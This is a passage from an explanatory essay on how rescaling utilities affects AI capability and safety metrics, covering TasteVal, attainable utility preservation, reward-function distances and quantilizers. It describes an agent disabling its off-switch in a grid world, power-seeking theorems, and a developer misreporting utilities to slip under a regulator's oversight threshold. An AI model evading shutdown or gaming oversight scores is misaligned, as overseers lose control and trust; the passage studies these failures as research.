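The other approach measures how much of a resource a system needs to reach a given result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses it to measure how well models choose experiments in AI research. On each of eight tasks, the model designs experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. Each run can use up to 40 hours on an H100, an AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. The best human attempt at each task is the baseline.

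A model's *compute multiplier* is the computing time the expert needed to reach a certain score, divided by the time the model needed. That score is the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert's run did worse and took 40 hours to reach its final score, and the model reached that score in 20, the multiplier is 2. Averages over runs and tasks are geometric means.

The multiplier for a run doesn't depend on the units of the task's score, because it uses only the time at which a run first reached a certain level. Replacing every score with its square root or logarithm would not change the multiplier. This is an advantage over normalization, which depends on the relative sizes of score differences.

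Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated a baseline-normalized score from the same runs, which sets a simple solution at 0 and the expert's final score at 1. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before, but the normalized score has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant sign of acceleration.

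Diminishing returns can produce such a difference. Suppose the expert reaches a normalized score of 0.9 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that ends its 40 hours at 0.9 has a compute multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. A later model that matches the expert's score at every point has a multiplier of 1. The later model's compute multiplier is four times as high, but its final score is only 11% higher.

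Both descriptions are correct, but the normalized score measures how much better the final results are, while the multiplier measures how much computing time better choices save. The difference affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their compute trend into the AI Futures Model, a model for forecasting AI development, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

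The compute multiplier also has a ceiling, because improvement beyond the expert's final score doesn't count. To get around this, Jaffe and Sherburn add GPT-4 and Opus 5.0 as reference points. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, then multiply by the ratios between references to express the result in human units. As with linked exams, this works only if the ratios would be similar for other models and tasks.

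TasteVal holds the tasks, the computing budget, the coding agent and the experts' skill fixed, and changing any of them could change the results. The choice of tasks matters most. Opus 5.5 has the highest multiplier, 2.30, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. On the seven tasks that both models accepted, Opus 5.5 scored 2.25 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 1.68. A different set of tasks could plausibly reverse that order. However, the two models' errors are correlated, so the overlap between their intervals makes the order look less certain than it is.

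A shorter budget would favor models that make quick progress and then stall. After the first 30 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method on four tasks, so models had to judge their own progress. This cut the multipliers of Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5 by half or more, though with so few tasks the drops were not statistically significant. Both multipliers fell by similar proportions, so their order stayed the same.

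Scores also depend on which resource the budget limits. Here it counts time on the chip but not the model's own thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, though the confidence interval included no improvement, and its total cost rose by 53%. Counting dollars instead of chip hours could therefore give the version that thinks less a higher score. It would also favor models over people, since an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

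## What the choice of scale does to risk metrics

A capability score with a badly chosen scale can rank systems wrongly, but it still measures how well they do their tasks. A normalized score is a much worse measure of danger. For example, a thermostat keeps a house comfortable 90% of the time in winter, and the house would never be warm enough without it. Another system tries to control as much of a country's computing power as it can. Its utility is the share it controls, which would be zero if it did nothing, and it gains control of 90%. Both systems score 0.9 under either range or baseline normalization.

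Dividing by the unit removes the stakes from the score, so a house and a country count the same. The score also omits harm to other people, but that is because the system's own utility function doesn't include it. If the second system cuts off hospitals to free up their computers, its score is still 0.9, and its raw gain wouldn't reflect the harm either.

To measure danger, we have to evaluate outcomes by what people want, as Marklund and colleagues do. But normalizing people's utilities can hide losses too. Suppose the worst outcome is the death of all eight billion people and each death counts equally. An accident that kills 8,000 people then lowers utility by only a millionth of its range, a figure that is less informative than the number of deaths.

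A high score might still be a warning sign if systems usually need power to get one. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines the argument that agents tend to seek power because it helps with a wide range of final goals. Tarsney puts every utility between 0 and 1, which is harmless here because each agent compares only its own options. He finds some truth in the argument but concludes that it may predict little, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The thermostat has no such chance, but its score of 0.9 doesn't show that.

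### Penalizing changes in what an agent can do

*Attainable utility preservation* is meant to limit harm without defining it. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give an agent a main task and a set of *auxiliary* goals, which can be random, and penalize it for changing how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals. For example, a robot that breaks a vase makes every goal involving vases harder, including goals its designers forgot to mention.

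Let Q_i(s, a) be the future reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = the sum over auxiliary goals of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

agent's reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is the reward for the main task and λ sets the strength of the restraint. The penalty covers increases in ability as well as decreases, because an agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes *better* able to achieve most goals.

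Without the scale, multiplying the auxiliary rewards by 100 would make the penalty 100 times as large. Turner and colleagues suggest dividing the penalty by either the penalty for some mild action or the agent's total ability if it does nothing, which is the sum of Q_i(s, ∅). Either choice removes the effect of multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by the same number, but only the mild action's penalty also removes the effect of adding a constant to them.

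Suppose doing nothing leaves the agent able to collect 100 on its one auxiliary goal, and some action cuts this to 80. The penalty is the loss divided by total ability, or 20/100 = 0.20. Adding 1 to the auxiliary reward at every step doesn't change the goal, but it does change the penalty. The experiments discount each later step by a factor of 0.996, so in a task that never ends this adds 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 to both totals, and the penalty falls to 20/350 = 0.057. Altair's formula had the same flaw, in that adding a constant changed its result.

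Neither scale determines how the auxiliary goals are weighted relative to each other. If we add a second goal on which the agent can collect 100 whatever it does, the penalty is 20/(100 + 100) = 0.10. Multiplying the second goal's rewards by 100 makes it 20/(100 + 10,000), or about 0.002, so the agent can do almost anything to the first goal with little penalty. In the experiments all auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, which amounts to choosing a common scale.

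The value of λ determines whether the agent does anything. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where, in most cases, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square and the episode then ends. The agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal after that, so the penalty equals the total ability, and the ratio of the two is 1. The reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ. The agent finishes when λ is 0.67, because it earns 0.33, but never finishes when λ is above 1, because it would lose reward by doing so. When λ is too small, the agent in one of the grids pushes a crate into a corner, where the crate stays stuck.

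The limit is 1 only because the designers set the reward for reaching the goal to 1. If they had set it to 10, the limit would be 10, and a λ of 0.67 would restrain the agent only a tenth as much. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the main reward by c requires multiplying λ by c to keep the behavior the same. We can therefore infer little about a safe λ for one system from a safe λ for another, unless we can compare the units of their main rewards.

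With suitable settings, the version that plans ahead avoided the side effects in all five grids, but a version without planning disabled its off-switch in one of them. We can see why from an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, or 0.004 after scaling, even though the agent has escaped a shutdown that would have lost it almost all of this reward. The version without planning left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, which also stopped it from finishing its tasks.

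The penalty also depends on the agent's abilities, not people's. In an interview with Turner on the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan pointed out that a broken vase matters because its owner has lost it. Turner replied that a robot's options are easier to specify than a person's, and that the owner's loss is limited if people can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want. Turner was less hopeful about using such methods on very powerful systems, because even if everyone could correctly limit an AI's impact, competition would push companies to allow a little more.

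### Distances between reward functions

Designers often learn a reward function from human data and want to know how much could go wrong if it differs from the true one. Reward functions that look very different can rank all policies the same way, so the standard methods normalize them before comparing them.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC, which takes three steps:

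1. Remove *potential shaping*, a bonus that an agent receives on entering a state and pays back on leaving it. Such bonuses don't change which policy is best.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two resulting functions, using chosen weights on the possible transitions between states.
3. Take √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC uses variance normalization, because it compares functions by their correlation, which divides each one by its standard deviation. Suppose the designer of System B, the delivery planner, rewards it only for delivering parcels within an hour of the promised time. The four outcomes then have rewards of 0, 0, 10 and 10, while their true utilities are 0, 6, 8 and 10. For a single choice like this, EPIC's first step just subtracts a constant from each function, which doesn't change the correlation. With the four outcomes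 weighted equally, the correlation is 0.80 and the EPIC distance is 0.31.

The distance is useful because it limits *regret*, the true utility lost by following the wrong reward function. A planner that maximizes the flawed reward might deliver everything an hour late, for a true utility of 8 instead of 10. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using the policy that is best for the wrong reward is at most

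16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ).

Here γ is the discount factor, K allows for transitions that the chosen weights underrate, and ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward function.

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object to measuring regret against that size. A reward function can contain large numbers even if the agent can't do much to affect its total reward. The weak machine described earlier can only move its expected utility between 4.9 and 5.1. A loss of 0.1 is half of that range, but it looks negligible next to a utility function that runs from 0 to 10.

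Their own distances, called STARC metrics, also standardize before comparing. The first step removes potential shaping and any differences in how a reward is spread over the possible next states, provided its expected value stays the same. The second divides each function by a measure of its size, which can be the range of expected returns that the agent's policies can achieve. The third measures the distance d between the results. If reward function R2 ranks policy π2 at least as high as π1, then by the standards of R1

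loss from using π2 instead of π1 ≤ U × (best achievable return − worst achievable return) × d,

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two reward functions. There is a matching lower limit, so for some pair of policies the loss is at least another constant times the same product. In the parcel example, the worst pair is delivering everything a day late and losing everything. The flawed reward rates both at 0, but the difference in true utility is 6, or 60% of the range.

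Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no distance can guarantee a lower limit in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy does equally well. STARC metrics avoid this problem by taking the environment into account.

The choice of unit also matters in practice. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small simulated worlds and measured how well different distances between the functions correlated with regret. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a STARC metric that used the same kind of unit. It fell to 0.05 when they kept EPIC's first step but based the unit and the distance on the largest single values.

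The values of these distances need careful interpretation. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, and puts unrelated reward functions near 0.5. With ordinary straight-line distance, however, they are √2/2 (about 0.71) apart. Estimates from samples can also be far off. In a test by Skalse and colleagues with continuous movement, the estimated distance was 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, which should be 0 apart, and 1.71 between two opposite ones. The estimates were in the right order, which is enough to rank reward functions but not to guarantee a maximum loss.

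Even an exact distance limits regret only as a share of the achievable range. If a point of utility is worth a dollar, the worst pair of policies in the parcel example costs the company $6 per parcel. If the parcels contain organs for transplant, the distance is still 0.31 and the share is still 60%, even though the loss now includes deaths. Skalse and colleagues argue that the absolute size of a loss isn't informative because it depends on the scale of the reward function, which is true when that scale is arbitrary. When a designer has stated the true utilities in dollars or lives, multiplying the share by the range gives the absolute loss. Anyone who reports one of these distances as evidence of safety should therefore report the range too.

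These distances also require a reference reward to compare a learned reward with. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for data sets that include the true rewards, and Gleave and colleagues say that comparing a learned reward with the true one is rarely possible outside benchmarks.

### Capping optimization at a percentile

A *quantilizer* limits how hard a system optimizes, and it does not need a unit of utility to do so. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Jessica Taylor proposed it as an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. The designer supplies a default distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. The system ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their default probabilities. (Here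 q is a number such as 0.1, not the achieved distribution.) With q = 1 the system imitates the default, and as q approaches 0 it picks the best action the default allows.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property on which the safety guarantee rests. The top actions have a total default probability of q, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them sum to 1. An action on the borderline gets whatever is left, which is no more than its own share. The quantilizer therefore never picks an action a with a probability above p(a)/q, where p(a) is its default probability. If every action has some hidden cost that is never negative, then

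expected cost ≤ the sum over actions of (p(a)/q) × cost(a) = (1/q) × the default's expected cost.

Suppose one default action in a thousand causes $50,000 of damage and the rest cause none, so the default's expected cost is $50. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most $500, and one with q = 0.01 at most $5,000. These limits apply even if the utility function ranks the damaging action first.

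The quantilizer's guarantee needs no normalization, because only the ranking of the actions matters. It also keeps the cost in dollars, unlike the distances between reward functions. Every choice by a quantilizer scores at least log₂(1/q) of Yudkowsky's bits, measured over actions. Each halving of q adds a bit to that minimum and doubles the maximum expected cost. For a single decision, then, how hard a system optimizes is directly linked to how much harm it could do. MIRI adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with the same limit on cost.

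The guarantee limits a quantilizer's expected cost to a multiple of the default's, so it is useful only if the default's expected cost is low. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares choosing an action to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks how anyone would estimate the expected error. A company might have records of 3,000 human decisions without a disaster, but if disasters happened once in every thousand decisions, a record this clean would occur about 5% of the time. If a disaster costs $1 billion, the default's expected cost could be as high as $1 million per decision, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise it to $100 million.

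Treating all actions as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because a harmful action then becomes more probable if it is listed in many versions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes a theorem on power-seeking that also covers quantilizers with a uniform default. Roughly, for most goals, such an agent is at least as likely to choose from a much larger set of outcomes as from a smaller one.

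The guarantee also depends on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. Suppose half of the default actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The default's expected hidden harm is then zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half, for an expected harm of 100. Carey extends the guarantee to cases like this, but the limit is weaker and depends on the largest possible hidden benefit. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have a maximum, only imitating the default offers any guarantee.

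MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A quantilizer that chooses separately at each step can multiply the probability of a given sequence of actions by 1/q each time. With q = 0.1, ten decisions could make a disastrous sequence ten billion times as likely as by default.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, though the real aim was to travel. Programs that fully optimized the flawed rewards did badly at the real tasks, and the quantilizers beat them in all three games. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the only one where the guarantee applied. The abstract's statement that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these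 tasks" is therefore too strong. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the best demonstrations, but a comment on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organization, still describes how to train one as an open problem.

### Goals that researchers infer

Nobody writes down a utility function for most current AI systems, so researchers who want to know what a language model values have to infer one. They can ask it to choose between pairs of outcomes many times and find utilities that fit its answers. A common formula makes the probability of choosing x over y equal to

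1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

If the model picks x 73% of the time, x is worth 1 more than y. If it picks x 99% of the time, the difference is 4.6.

Fitted utilities are measured in units of the randomness in a model's answers, which developers can adjust with a setting called *temperature*. For one-word answers, doubling the temperature halves every difference between fitted utilities but doesn't change the model's order of preference. Raw fitted utilities therefore can't show that one model has a stronger preference for something than another does.

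Dividing by the range or the standard deviation removes the effect of temperature but brings back the problems with extreme outcomes. The range depends most on the utility differences that are hardest to estimate from the data. If a model picks the best outcome over the second-best 99.9% of the time, the fitted utility difference between them is 6.9, compared with 4.6 at 99%. But a model with a true rate of 99% has a 37% chance of picking the best outcome every time in 100 questions, so a short test often can't distinguish the two rates. If the model never picks the second-best outcome, no finite difference fits best.

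The normalized difference also depends on which questions are asked. Suppose that for some model, the fitted utility difference between staying on and being shut down is 2. If the other questions are about everyday events, and the standard deviation of all the utilities is 1, the normalized difference is 2. If the questions also cover wars and pandemics, and the standard deviation is 4, it is 0.5. Someone who didn't know that both results came from the same model might conclude that one model was four times as attached to staying on as another. Ratios of utility differences within one model don't have this problem.

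A model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict what it does when it can act. Measuring maximum entropy goal-directedness could test whether the goal inferred from those answers predicts the model's behavior.

### Goals that someone reports

If a score has consequences, the people who report the goal have a reason to shape what they report. Range normalization stops them from gaining influence by multiplying their utilities, but not from misreporting the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes. *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) analyzes this misreporting under relative utilitarianism, the rule that Dhillon and Mertens derived from their axioms. Several people divide a stock of goods, and each can report any utility function that is increasing and concave in the amount they receive. The rule picks the division with the highest total of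 normalized utilities.

Suppose Alice and Bob divide a cake, and each values every part of it equally. If both are honest, every division has the same total utility. But if Alice claims that 90% of the cake would satisfy her completely, her reported utility rises by 1/90 per percentage point of cake and Bob's by only 1/100, so maximizing the total gives her 90%. Bob can then claim that 80% would satisfy him, and get 80%. They can keep undercutting each other until both claim to need exactly half. Each then gets half, and neither can gain by changing their report.

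Sobel proves a general version of this result. Suppose people start with equal budgets and trade at market prices according to their true preferences. With some constraints, any division they could reach this way is a stable outcome of the reporting game. Under certain conditions, these are the only stable outcomes in which nobody randomizes. The division can therefore be fair even though the reports are false. But the reports in the cake example would be useless as measurements, since they make Alice and Bob look indifferent to half the cake.

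A developer reporting the goal of a single system has no competitor like Bob. In the following table, B makes the same deliveries in every row. No report reverses the order of the outcomes, although some rank different outcomes equally.

| Reported utilities, from lost to on time | Range | Variance | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 8, 10 (true) | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.875 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
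| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| 0, 10, 10, 10 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Suppose a regulator requires extra oversight for systems with a range-normalized score above 0.3. The developer can avoid this oversight by reporting that any delivered parcel is as good as any other, which lowers the score to 0.25. Adding an impossible crash to the list of outcomes would lower the score much further. The developer could also advertise a score of 0.50 to customers by reporting that a parcel a day late is as bad as a lost one.

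The regulator could prevent this by writing its own list of outcomes and their utilities. The score would then measure how the system affects what the regulator cares about. If the regulator has also decided how many dollars or lives would be lost in each outcome, it can limit the expected loss directly. Dividing that loss by a range would only hide how large it is.
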